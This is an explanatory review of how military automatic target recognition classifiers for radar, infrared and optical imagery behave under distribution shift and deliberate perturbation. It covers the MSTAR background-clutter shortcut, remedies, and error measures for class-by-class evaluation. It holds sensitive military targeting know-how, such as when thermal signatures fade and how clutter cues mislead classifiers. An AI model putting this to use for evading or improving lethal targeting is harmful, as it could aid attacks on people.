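# How Military Target Classifiers Hold Up Under Changed Conditions and Deliberate Perturbation

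## What target classifiers do and what can change around them

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of algorithms to find and identify objects in sensor data. The target classifier is the part of an ATR system that assigns each detected object to a class. The data usually come from a camera, infrared imager or radar on an aircraft, satellite, ground vehicle or missile, and the objects of military interest include tanks, trucks, ships and aircraft. Early radar operators listened to the returned signal as sound and learned to tell one kind of aircraft from another. Most current systems use neural networks, which learn from labelled example images.

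Armed forces use target classifiers in places and seasons for which the developers collected no data, and against opponents who want targets to be mislabeled. Whether a classifier performs as well under those conditions as it did in testing depends on what data the algorithm receives, how the sensor produced that data, and what has changed since training.

### From sensor to label

The standard design for radar goes back to a system that Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed in 1993. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, divide it into three stages. Prescreening quickly scans a large scene and discards the areas that plainly hold no target. Discrimination examines the remaining regions of interest more closely and rejects false alarms from clutter, which is everything in the image apart from the object and its shadow. Classification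 then assigns what is left to a category or a specific model. Recent papers use "detection" for the first two stages together, but older ones often used it for prescreening alone, so detection rates from different decades do not always cover the same steps.

After detecting an object, the software cuts out a chip, a small image around that object, for classification. Srinivas (2013), in *Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification*, reduced every chip to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it. Most neural networks for radar ATR also start from ready-made chips, according to *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018). Their accuracy figures therefore don't account for vehicles that detection would have missed. Some designs merge the stages. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, used one network that locates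 and classifies vehicles in a single pass over an infrared frame.

The classifier turns a chip x into one score s(k, x) for each class k on its list, and the system declares the class with the highest score:

k* = argmax over k of s(k, x)

Srinivas obtained the score from two probability models per class, one for images of that class and one for images of all the others. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to the chip. A neural network usually converts its raw outputs z(k) into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

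p(k) = exp z(k) / Σj exp z(j)

Suppose a network with three classes returns 0.55 for tank, 0.40 for military truck and 0.05 for civilian truck. The system picks the class with the highest score and declares a tank, and a user who sees only the label does not learn how close the second score was. This rule also has no "none of these" option. An image chip of a haystack still produces three scores that add up to 1, and it is labeled as one of the three vehicles. A designer can add a threshold below which the system withholds a label, but this helps only if unfamiliar objects receive low scores.

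### How the three kinds of sensor form an image

An optical camera is passive. Its lens focuses light from the scene, which by day is mostly reflected sunlight, onto photosensors, so an object's appearance depends on the lighting as well as on its colour and shape. A low sun lengthens shadows, an overcast sky softens them, haze reduces contrast, and thick cloud hides the ground from an aircraft above it. Some detail usually remains visible in a shadow because the atmosphere scatters enough sunlight to illuminate the blocked area, as Ager explains in *An introduction to synthetic aperture radar imaging* (2013). Paint and cut branches directly change the colours and outlines that the camera records.

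A thermal infrared camera is passive too, but it records the radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, so it works in darkness. It measures only surfaces. The inside of a car engine reaches 600 to 700 °C, according to *Remote Detection of Idling Cars Using Infrared Imaging and Deep Networks* (2018), while the bodywork that the camera records stays below the coolant's 90 to 105 °C. On a military vehicle, the useful heat pattern comes from the engine, exhaust, tracks and sun-heated structures, which *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists as cues. A tank that has stood overnight with its engine off lacks most of this pattern. The temperature of the ground matters as well. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) describes test flights to find people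 acting as poachers, during which the ground came close to human body temperature around solar noon and for several hours afterwards. A vehicle at a similar temperature would also be hard to distinguish from the ground.

An infrared image gets weaker with distance because the air absorbs part of the radiation and the object covers fewer pixels. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) models this using N, the number of light-dark cycles that the imager can resolve across the target, and N50, the number at which recognition succeeds half the time. In the usual form of such models, the probability of recognition is r^E / (1 + r^E), where r = N/N50 and E = 2.7 + 0.7r. If the range doubles and nothing else changes, N halves, and a recognition probability of 50 per cent falls to about 11 per cent. These models predict the performance of human observers,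 so the figure is only a rough guide to how steep the loss can be for an algorithm.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) supplies its own microwave illumination, so clouds and darkness make little difference. An antenna on a moving aircraft or satellite sends pulses to the side and records the strength, delay and phase of the echoes (the phase is the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives). The distance to the reflecting surface is R = cT/2, where T is the delay and c is the speed of light. Resolving fine detail along the flight path would otherwise require an antenna often several hundred metres long. Doerry and Dickey's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR)?* describes how the aircraft instead collects echoes while flying that distance, and a computer combines them as if one long antenna had received them. The resolution along the path is λ/(2Δθ), where λ is the wavelength and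 Δθ is the angle that the flown stretch spans as seen from the target. To resolve 0.3 metres with a 3-centimetre wave, Δθ must be 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, whatever the distance to the target.

Radar reflections change how a vehicle looks in ways that have no counterpart in a photograph. Flat ground and still water reflect most of the energy away from the antenna and appear dark. Metal surfaces that meet at a right angle reflect it straight back, so a vehicle often appears as a few bright points with a black shadow behind them. Those points depend on the exact viewing direction. *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (2026) includes images of SLICY, a test object built from simple shapes. Three of its reflecting centres disappeared when the azimuth (the compass direction of view) changed from about 1 degree to about 4, while the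 depression angle (the angle below the horizontal at which the sensor looks at the object) stayed at 45 degrees. SLICY's plain surfaces may make it an extreme case, but real vehicles also have flat plates.

The depression angle also sets the length of the shadow. On level ground, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a radar shadow of 9.3 metres at 15 degrees and 2.5 metres at 45 degrees. At steep angles, the top of a tall object can be nearer to the antenna than its base, and the image then places the top in front of the base, an effect called layover. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a large collection of radar images of civilian vehicles, includes cars in the shadow of nearby buildings and roadside trees, and vehicles in woodland that are obscured by layover from the trees. The soil also affects the image, because part of the radar energy bounces between vehicle and ground before it returns. Camus, Monteux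 and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, trained classifiers on simulated radar images and tested them on real ones. Accuracy could fall by more than 4 per cent when the training images left out the variety of ground surfaces.

### Distribution shift

Each of these effects can make the images in use differ from the images in training. Let x be a chip and y its true class. The training data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of image and class, and the deployment data follow another, Q(x, y). Distribution shift means that Q differs from P. Camus and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which the two are too dissimilar. This narrower use reflects the practical concern, since small differences are always present and only some of them reduce accuracy. Because P(x, y) =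 P(y) P(x | y), the difference can lie in how the members of a class look, how common the classes are, or which classes exist.

When appearance changes, Q(x | y) differs from P(x | y), meaning that the same tanks and trucks produce different images. Safdar and colleagues trained their infrared network on a US Army image database, using vehicles at 1.0 to 2.5 kilometres by day and by night. At those ranges it reached a mean average precision, which measures both finding objects and labelling them correctly, of 99.6 per cent. At 3.0 kilometres it reached 37.7 per cent, with 62.2 for the T-72 tank and 16.3 for a pickup truck. The drop is large even after a generous allowance for the first figure, which probably overstates the network's performance. The database holds one short video per vehicle, range and time of day, so test frames at the trained ranges came from the same videos as the training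 frames.

When class frequencies change, Q(y) differs from P(y), but the distribution of images within each class stays the same. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of military and civilian trucks is used on a public road where 1 truck in 20 is military. It receives a chip of a kind that military trucks produce four times as often as civilian trucks do. With equal numbers, the probability that the truck is military is 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent. On the road it is 4/(4 + 19), about 17 per cent. The more probable label for the same chip therefore changes from military to civilian, even though the sensor, light and vehicles are the same.

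A class is new if P(y) was zero and Q(y) is above zero. For example, an opponent might field a newly built missile launcher that isn't on the classifier's list. Under the highest-score rule, the classifier labels the launcher as a tank or a truck. Training on more images of the old classes doesn't help, because the correct label is still missing.

Whether a difference counts as a changed appearance or a new class depends partly on how the developers defined the class list. A T-72 with added side skirts is a changed appearance if the class is "T-72" and a new class if the list separates variants. Deployments also tend to combine all three kinds of change. A unit that moves from a desert range to a town in winter encounters colder vehicles against different clutter, far more civilian traffic, and some machines that are not on the list.

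### Changes that someone chooses

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chooses because it makes a classifier or detector err. The change can be in the image file, where it may be too small for a person to notice, or on the physical object. Distribution shift, such as a change in weather or traffic, occurs without regard to the classifier. Because a perturbation is chosen for its effect, it can be far smaller than the difference between noon and dusk and still cause more errors.

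Average accuracy over typical conditions measures how well a classifier handles changes such as weather, but not how well it withstands an opponent. If a classifier correctly labels 99 of 100 slight variations of one scene, its expected accuracy is 99 per cent when the variation occurs at random, but zero when an opponent knows the one failure and can bring it about.

Camouflage falls between changed conditions and deliberate perturbation. A crew that covers a vehicle with a net is deliberately hiding it from any observer, but Safdar and colleagues count such concealment among the ordinary difficulties of military imagery. A standard net changes how the vehicle looks to the classifier, and developers can collect examples of that change. The net becomes an adversarial perturbation when someone chooses its pattern for the errors it causes in an algorithm. Developers also produce perturbations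 themselves. Camus and colleagues altered their training images to lower the network's predictions as far as possible, aiming to make the trained classifier more robust.

### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix shows which vehicles a classifier mistakes for which, information that a single accuracy figure omits. Automatic target recognition (ATR) researchers have used it since the early systems at Lincoln Laboratory. It is a table of counts with one row for each true class and one column for each declared class. In this hypothetical test, the classifier received 100 tanks, 100 military trucks and 300 civilian trucks.

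| True class | Declared tank | Declared military truck | Declared civilian truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| Military truck | 6 | 74 | 20 | 100 |
| Civilian truck | 3 | 57 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 99 | 139 | 262 | 500 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 404 out of 500, for an overall accuracy of about 81 per cent. Each row shows how the classifier labelled vehicles of one true class. Of the 100 military trucks, it labelled 74 correctly, 20 as civilian trucks and 6 as tanks. Each column shows the true classes of the vehicles that received one label. The classifier labelled 139 vehicles "military truck", of which 74 were military trucks, 57 were civilian trucks and 8 were tanks. A commander who acted on that label would be wrong about the vehicle 47 per cent of the time, and 41 per cent of the time the vehicle would be civilian.

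A change in class frequencies also affects rows and columns differently. If the test had contained 3,000 civilian trucks and the classifier had made mistakes at the same rate, the tank and military-truck rows would be unchanged, but the "military truck" column would contain 570 civilian trucks and the same 74 military ones. Some publications put the declared classes in the rows, so the reader has to check the orientation before drawing conclusions from either rows or columns.

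### Why military images are scarce

Developers could reduce much of this trouble if they could photograph every relevant vehicle in every relevant condition. That is expensive for civilian cars and mostly impossible for an adversary's equipment, because developers can't borrow it and the existing images come from chance encounters, with no control over angle or weather. A captured vehicle helps, but it is only one example in one state of repair. Safdar and colleagues attribute the lack of large labelled infrared datasets of military objects to confidentiality. Labelling also requires experts, and Zhou and colleagues note that even experts can make mistakes when reflections are weak or vehicles look alike.

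The number of possible combinations makes the shortage worse. A radar signature varies with azimuth, depression angle, sensor, ground and the state of the vehicle, since turrets rotate, doors open and crews attach fuel tanks. Camus and colleagues simulated 21,600 images of ten vehicles, then used 30 versions of the ground surface to expand the set to 648,000, which still did not cover every way a vehicle can differ. One graphics processor produced the larger set in under four hours, which no flight campaign could match. They used ready-made 3D models from the internet and did not adjust them to the vehicles in the test, roughly as someone without measurements of the real vehicles would have to do. Classifiers trained on the simulated images reached 86 per cent accuracy on real images of the ten vehicles, and 87 per cent when the training images included the ground variations.

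Most developers therefore work with an incomplete reference library, the stored images of known objects that the system compares with each new image. Shaya (2026) observes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that such libraries always have gaps. The largest public radar collection of vehicles that he knows of, ATRNet-STAR, contains 40 civilian models and no military ones. For military vehicles, researchers have relied for more than 25 years on MSTAR, a public set of radar images from a single American programme in the 1990s.

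## Radar benchmarks and the background shortcut since 1995

MSTAR, the best-known test of radar target classifiers, covers ten military vehicles. Neural networks now label about 99 per cent of its standard test images correctly. Researchers have known since 2004 that classifiers can achieve part of such scores by using the grass around the vehicles.

### The MSTAR images and their test protocols

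MSTAR stands for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. Sandia National Laboratory collected its images with an X-band radar (about 10 gigahertz) at a resolution of 0.3 metres. The vehicles are two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four armoured troop carriers and patrol vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. The radar imaged them from all sides, in azimuth steps of about one degree. All the sites were flat grassland in New Mexico, northern Florida and northern Alabama, according to *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

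Ross and colleagues described the standard protocols in 1998. Under standard operating conditions, developers train a classifier on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. With all the variants of the T-72 and BMP-2 included, there are 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images. The two sets are very similar because they show the same individual vehicles, identified by serial number, in similar scenes. Shadows on level ground are only about 14 per cent longer at 15 degrees than at 17.

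Under extended operating conditions, the test images differ from the training images in a specified way. To test a change of angle, developers usually train on four vehicles at 17 degrees and test on the same four at 30 degrees. To test a change of configuration, they use T-72s with different accessories, such as fuel containers. All 2,710 images in this test show T-72s, so a classifier that labelled every vehicle a T-72 would get a perfect score. To test a change of version, they use variants of the T-72 and BMP-2 that were absent from training.

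Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, compared the methods published by then. For classifiers trained on three vehicles at 17 degrees, they reported an average accuracy of 98.15 per cent at 30 degrees and 76.32 per cent at 45 degrees. The 18 methods in their table average slightly less, at 96.4 and 73.2 per cent. At 45 degrees the best method reached 91.7 per cent and the worst 36.3, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three classes. These averages are now mostly of historical interest, because most of the methods described each test image as a combination of a few training images, and only one was a convolutional neural network, the type that has since become common.

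The survey also found that researchers had created more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 versions of the extended tests, so many published scores were not comparable. The test images were also available in advance, so anyone could tune a method to them. The images themselves had a more basic flaw that let some methods score highly even when the target was absent from the scene.

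### How researchers found the background shortcut

A classifier takes a background shortcut when it uses clutter, instead of the object, to tell classes apart. Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that this affected MSTAR. According to Shaya's summary of their work, several ATR methods scored highly by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images. Schumacher and colleagues warned against assuming that MSTAR results would carry over to real conditions. Their warning predates the deep networks that now dominate the field, which suggests that the MSTAR data are at fault at least as much as any one type of algorithm.

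MSTAR remained the benchmark despite the warning. Twelve years later, in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) still had to justify a new set of images by pointing out that some methods classified MSTAR images well with the targets hidden.

Researchers then began to examine which regions of an image neural networks rely on. Shaya reports two such studies from 2018. Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, to a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. When they removed everything outside the vehicles' outlines, accuracy was 97.2 per cent. With the shadow alone, it was 77.0 per cent. F. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it reached more than 40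 per cent accuracy, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes.

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, took a network that scored 98.17 per cent on complete chips and blacked out regions of the test images, using an existing segmentation of MSTAR that marks the target, shadow and clutter in each chip. By Shaya's account, accuracy fell to 27 per cent without the target and almost as far, to 33 per cent, without the grass clutter. Removing the shadow had the least effect.

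Removing the clutter barely reduced accuracy for Heiligers and Huizing but reduced it by 65 points for Belloni and colleagues. This is probably because Heiligers and Huizing trained on segmented vehicles, while Belloni and colleagues masked only the test images. A network trained on complete chips was never trained on vehicles surrounded by black, so some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar input and not from the missing clutter. Masking both the training and test images avoids this problem, but it measures how much class information a region contains, which can be more than an ordinary network uses when given the whole chip.

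### Why grass can identify a vehicle

The team behind the 2023 network paper also investigated the cause. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues measured each region's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the clutter C, the target T and the shadow S. Let v be the network's score for the correct class when some regions stay visible and weak noise replaces the others. The contribution of the clutter is then

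φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each bracket is the change in score when the clutter becomes visible, and the weights average these changes over every order in which the three regions could appear. Dividing this average by the combined size of all three regions' contributions gives the clutter's share.

The clutter share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent across eight networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny, which had the highest test accuracy at 98.2 per cent, also had the highest clutter share, at 49.7 per cent compared with 27.4 per cent for the vehicle. A developer who chose among the eight by their MSTAR scores would therefore have picked the network that relied most on clutter.

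Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to brightness. They computed the signal-to-clutter ratio of each chip, which is 20 log₁₀ of the ratio of mean target brightness to mean clutter brightness. A vehicle four times as bright as its surroundings has a signal-to-clutter ratio of about 12 decibels. This value differed between classes, and the pattern across classes was nearly the same in the training and test images. All the sites were grassland, but how strongly vegetation reflects radar depends on its height, density and water content. If a crew left each vehicle on its own patch of ground throughout the collection, the echo of that patch would indicate the class. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed because, as Shaya points out, the collection details that might explain the correlation are not public.

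To test whether brightness contributed to the networks' reliance on clutter, the team rescaled the clutter in each chip so that the signal-to-clutter ratio took a random value between 11 and 14 decibels, regardless of class. Clutter then contributed less to the networks' decisions, but networks with many parameters still relied on it because rescaling changes its brightness but not its texture.

### The shortcut in a newer benchmark

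All of these experiments used MSTAR, so they could not show whether a larger and more varied collection would fix the problem. In a single-author preprint with public code, Shaya tested this on ATRNet-STAR, which shows civilian vehicles in five scenes, and repeated the MSTAR experiment for comparison. His main network was ConvNeXt-Small, already pretrained on ordinary photographs, and he trained it three times for each result.

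Shaya placed a square over each vehicle and compared four inputs. The full input was the whole chip. For the background-only input he set the pixels inside the square to zero, and for the target-only input he set those outside it to zero. The mask-position input contained no radar image, only a map of where the square was. He included this control because ATRNet-STAR vehicles are not always centred, so their position might have revealed their class. The square was the same size on every chip within a test, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. He applied the same masking in training and testing.

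| Input (accuracy in per cent) | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chip | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Target only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Mask position only | not applicable | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The MSTAR background figure comes from chips of 128 by 128 pixels with the central 96 by 96 set to zero, which leaves a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. Zeroing only the central 64 by 64 gave almost the same score, 74.9 per cent. This helps to rule out shadows as the source of most of the background-only score. Heiligers and Huizing had shown that shadows carry a lot of information about the vehicle, and a long shadow can extend beyond the zeroed square. If shadows were responsible for most of the score, the larger square should have reduced it much more. A small network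 without pretraining showed the same effect, scoring 80.6 per cent on full chips and 61.8 per cent on the 16-pixel frame.

On the standard ATRNet-STAR test, a network reached 63.3 per cent accuracy from the background alone, about 25 times the rate for guessing. The mask-position result shows that the vehicle's placement explains very little of this. The benchmark's random division of chips, 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing, may explain more. Shaya notes that chips of one vehicle from neighbouring azimuths are near-duplicates, and a random division puts such pairs on both sides. The network may therefore have recognised particular patches of ground seen in training from almost the same direction. Even so, recognising backgrounds helps a classifier on the official test, so a high score is weak evidence that it has learned the vehicles.

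### How a useful cue becomes misleading

Suppose a classifier must tell a tank from a truck, and in its training images the tank stands on wet grass, which gives strong echoes, while the truck stands on dry grass. Strong grass echoes are four times as common around the tank. If an image shows them and the vehicle's own echoes favour the tank by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 12 to 1 for the tank, assuming the two clues are independent within each class. Within that collection, the grass makes correct answers more certain.

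Now a truck stands on wet grass at a new site. Its own echoes favour "truck" by 3 to 1, but the classifier still treats the bright ground as evidence for "tank" by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 3 for "tank", so the classifier mislabels a truck that it would have identified correctly from the truck's echoes alone.

The last column of the table shows this on real images. Shaya used the official split by scene, training on sandstone and bare soil and testing on factory, urban and woodland scenes. On validation chips from the training scenes, the network reached 96.8 per cent accuracy with the full chip and 75.6 per cent with the background alone. In the new scenes, the background-only network was only slightly more accurate than one given the position of the mask. Removing the background raised overall accuracy in these scenes from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent. Accuracy rose from 23.9 to 32.5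 per cent in the factory scene, from 22.2 to 30.2 in the urban scene and from 20.0 to 23.9 in woodland.

This is good evidence that the background did harm, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points of full-chip accuracy lost between the training scenes and the new ones. The accuracy of a network that saw only the square around the vehicle still fell from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent. That square still contained some clutter, because it measured 80 by 80 pixels, while the median box around a vehicle was 45 by 45, about a third of the area. A tighter mask might therefore recover more. But the vehicles can also look different in a new scene, because nearby objects can hide parts of them and the ground affects their echoes.

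### A radar foundation model

ConvNeXt had been pretrained on photographs, and a network pretrained on radar images might have relied more on the vehicle. To test this, Shaya repeated the controls with SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted to specific tasks). Its developers pretrained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and training it to fill them in.

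On full chips, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt were almost equal. Both scored 99.1 per cent on MSTAR, and SARATR-X scored 91.3 per cent against ConvNeXt's 90.8 on the standard ATRNet-STAR test. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent against 73.3 on MSTAR and 67.5 against 63.3 on ATRNet-STAR, and it was ahead in every training run. This shows that SARATR-X can extract more class information from the background when nothing else is available. Shaya goes further and concludes that it relies on the background more. The scene-change results give his conclusion some further support, because removing the background raised SARATR-X's accuracy from 16.8 to 26.1 per cent, a slightly larger gain than ConvNeXt's.

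Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a network to model terrain texture, which helps with reconstruction and also happens to separate the classes within one collection, but he has not tested this. The experiment also does not show that radar pretraining is worse in new scenes. ConvNeXt beat SARATR-X by 6 points on those scenes, but SARATR-X leads by 3 points in the official benchmark results, so the order depends on how developers train the networks.

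The experiments have other limits. Setting pixels to zero produces inputs unlike any real scene, and using the same mask in training and testing only reduces this problem. Shaya tried one main architecture and one foundation model, each with one training procedure, and gave them image brightness but not phase. For the masking experiments on the standard ATRNet-STAR test, he limited training to 800 chips per class, which lowered the full-chip score. None of these limits explains why tens of points of accuracy remain when the vehicle is removed. He recommends reporting background-only and target-only accuracy beside every headline score, which requires two extra training runs per setting.

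### What the remedies achieve

The obvious remedy is to remove the clutter from the images. This should help when the scene changes, and MSTAR allows a small test because its images come from several fields. In their network paper, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on three vehicles in one field and tested them on the same vehicles in two others. They segmented the images with a constant false alarm rate detector, a standard radar method that keeps pixels much brighter than their surroundings. They tried it with two existing networks: A-ConvNet, which is small, and ECCNet, which has an attention module that learns to give some parts of the image more weight. They also built their own network, HDANet.

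| Method (accuracy in per cent) | Standard test | 30° depression angle | New field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 98.1 | 89.5 | 69.1 |
| A-ConvNet with segmentation | 94.9 | 93.6 | 85.3 |
| ECCNet | 98.7 | 94.1 | 76.9 |
| ECCNet with segmentation | 96.7 | 94.3 | 83.4 |
| HDANet | 99.6 | 96.3 | 94.8 |

Segmentation raised A-ConvNet's score by 16 points in the new fields but lowered it by 3 on the standard test, so a researcher who looked only at the standard test would have rejected segmentation. Part of the drop comes from lost information, because the detector also removes the shadow. On T-72s with different accessories, segmentation lowered A-ConvNet's score from 96.7 to 91.4 per cent, which Li and colleagues attribute to the loss of the gun barrel's outline in the shadow. A network can also use the edge of a sharp mask as a cue.

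HDANet learns a soft mask inside the network instead of making a sharp cut, using rough outlines of the vehicle as a guide. It also trains on altered copies of each image so that small changes in the vehicle's echoes matter less. It reached 94.8 per cent in the new fields, the largest measured improvement among these remedies. But a basic version of the network, with neither the mask nor the altered copies, already reached 86.6 per cent, although its results varied widely between training runs. The altered copies brought it to 87.1, the mask to 92.3 and training on matched pairs of copies to 94.8. The test was also easy in some respects, with three classes and only flat grass fields.

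Cropping the chip more tightly is simpler but reduces the influence of clutter less. ECCNet used only the central quarter of the image's area, yet Li and colleagues put the clutter's share of its correct answers at 47 per cent. HDANet's share was 15 per cent with the full chip. ECCNet's crop still included the grass next to the vehicle, and its attention module did not solve the problem because a module trained on biased images can learn to give weight to the clutter.

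Developers can also break the link between clutter and class by pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds during training, as Geng and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to Shaya, Geng's team found that swapping the clutter in the test images reduced accuracy to between 50 and 60 per cent, which indicates how much such training would have to recover. The method is also physically limited because a pasted vehicle keeps the echoes from its original site.

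Causal regularisation is meant to suppress the background without outlining the vehicle. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) added a second network that weights each feature the classifier extracts, to strengthen features of the vehicle and weaken those of the background. On the standard MSTAR test, this raised the accuracy of four networks by 0.9 to 5.8 percentage points. A-ConvNet, which was already trained on randomly cropped images, gained the least. With VGG16, a widely used image network, accuracy rose from 96.4 to 98.4 per cent at 30 degrees and from 90.9 to 94.0 per cent on T-72s in other configurations.

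These gains are weak evidence that the method removes the shortcut. Clutter predicts the class in the standard MSTAR test, so a classifier that stopped using it would be unlikely to improve on that test and might get worse, as both networks did with segmentation. The training objective also does not identify which features come from the background. It rewards any weights that help predict the class, and in MSTAR the grass helps. Dong and colleagues found that their networks were more accurate when trained on tight crops than on full chips, the opposite of Shaya's result on MSTAR. Their networks scored lower to begin with and were trained without altered copies of the images, which may explain the difference. Dong's team did not test a change of scene or measure how much the improved networks still relied on clutter.

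Better test data would expose the shortcut in any algorithm. The Cranfield University group behind the 2017 dataset imaged scale models of three armoured vehicles in a laboratory, using different backgrounds for training and testing. Belloni and colleagues reported a score of 92.5 per cent on these images for a type of network that scored 98.2 per cent on MSTAR. Without altered copies of the images added to the training data, the scores were 78.5 and 95.5 per cent respectively. The turret positions and depression angles also differed between training and testing, so the background explains an unknown part of the gap.

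None of these studies tested a remedy on the scene change in ATRNet-STAR, which has more vehicles and surroundings that differ far more than two fields of grass do. Shaya proposes to compare three remedies there: fading the background in steps during training, pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds, and penalising a network for attention outside the vehicle's box.

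## Counting errors class by class

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still get one vehicle wrong nearly every time. The MSTAR programme ran regular independent tests of its classifiers. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) describes what the evaluators learned in three years about choosing test conditions and defining figures of merit. A confusion matrix for ten vehicles has 100 entries, too many for comparing systems at a glance. *Performance measures for summarizing confusion matrices* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 2002) examines the advantages and drawbacks of the measures that US Air Force programmes used to condense it.

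### What each measure leaves out

Let n(i, j) be the number of test objects of true class i that the classifier declares to be class j. Three measures describe a single class:

recall(i) = n(i, i) / Σj n(i, j)

precision(j) = n(j, j) / Σi n(i, j)

false-declaration rate(j) = Σi≠j n(i, j) / Σi≠j Σk n(i, k)

Recall is the share of tanks that the classifier calls tanks. Precision is the share of "tank" labels that are correct. The false-declaration rate is the share of other vehicles that the classifier calls tanks. The table applies these measures to the invented test of 500 vehicles described earlier.

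| Class (per cent) | Recall | Precision | False-declaration rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 90.0 | 90.9 | 2.3 | 90.5 |
| Military truck | 74.0 | 53.2 | 16.3 | 61.9 |
| Civilian truck | 80.0 | 91.6 | 11.0 | 85.4 |

Recall does not count false labels, so a classifier that labelled every vehicle a tank would have a tank recall of 100 per cent. A classifier can also have high precision and still miss many targets. If it declared only one tank, correctly, and missed the other 99, its tank precision would be 100 per cent. The false-declaration rate pools errors from all the other classes. The 16.3 per cent rate for military trucks combines the 19 per cent of civilian trucks and the 8 per cent of tanks that were mislabelled as military trucks, and these two errors have very different consequences.

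F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either is low. Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, 79.3 per cent here, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. It shows whether a classifier works reasonably well across its whole list, but one failed class barely affects it when the list is long. With 40 classes, a vehicle type that the classifier never recognises lowers the average directly by at most 2.5 points. Shaya calculated macro-averaged F1 for all his radar experiments and found it within 1 to 3 points of plain accuracy.

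Worst-class accuracy is the lowest recall of any class:

worst-class accuracy = min over i of recall(i)

In the example it is 74 per cent. Every class scores at least that, but the figure doesn't show how many classes are close to it or which wrong labels the vehicles receive.

Cost-weighted error takes account of those labels. It multiplies each kind of mistake by a cost c(i, j), with zero cost for correct answers, and divides the total by the number of objects N:

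cost-weighted error = (1/N) Σi Σj c(i, j) n(i, j)

If every mistake has a weight of 1, this measure is the ordinary error rate, 19 per cent in the example. Suppose instead that calling a civilian truck military, whether the label is "tank" or "military truck", has a weight of 10, and every other mistake has a weight of 1. Calling civilian trucks military then accounts for 62.5 per cent of the mistakes but 94 per cent of the weighted total. The measure gives the expected harm per object if the weights are right, but it doesn't show whether a bad result comes from a few heavily weighted mistakes or many lightly weighted ones.

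### Rare targets and false labels

Precision depends on how many civilian vehicles there are for each target. If r is the recall for targets, f is the share of civilian vehicles that the classifier declares to be targets, and m is the number of civilian vehicles per target, then

precision = r / (r + f × m)

A classifier with a recall of 95 per cent might also declare 2 per cent of civilian vehicles to be targets. If there is one civilian vehicle per target, 0.95/(0.95 + 0.02), or 98 per cent, of its declarations are correct. With ten civilian vehicles per target, the figure falls to 83 per cent, and with a hundred it falls to 32 per cent, because there are then 200 false declarations for every 95 correct ones.

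Test sets rarely contain such a mix. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, built ten simulated missions from MSTAR images for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They varied the share of targets, but even their "target-poor" mission contained 30 per cent targets. The classifier in the example would be right in 95 per cent of its declarations there. A system could pass such a test and still produce mostly false alarms on an ordinary road.

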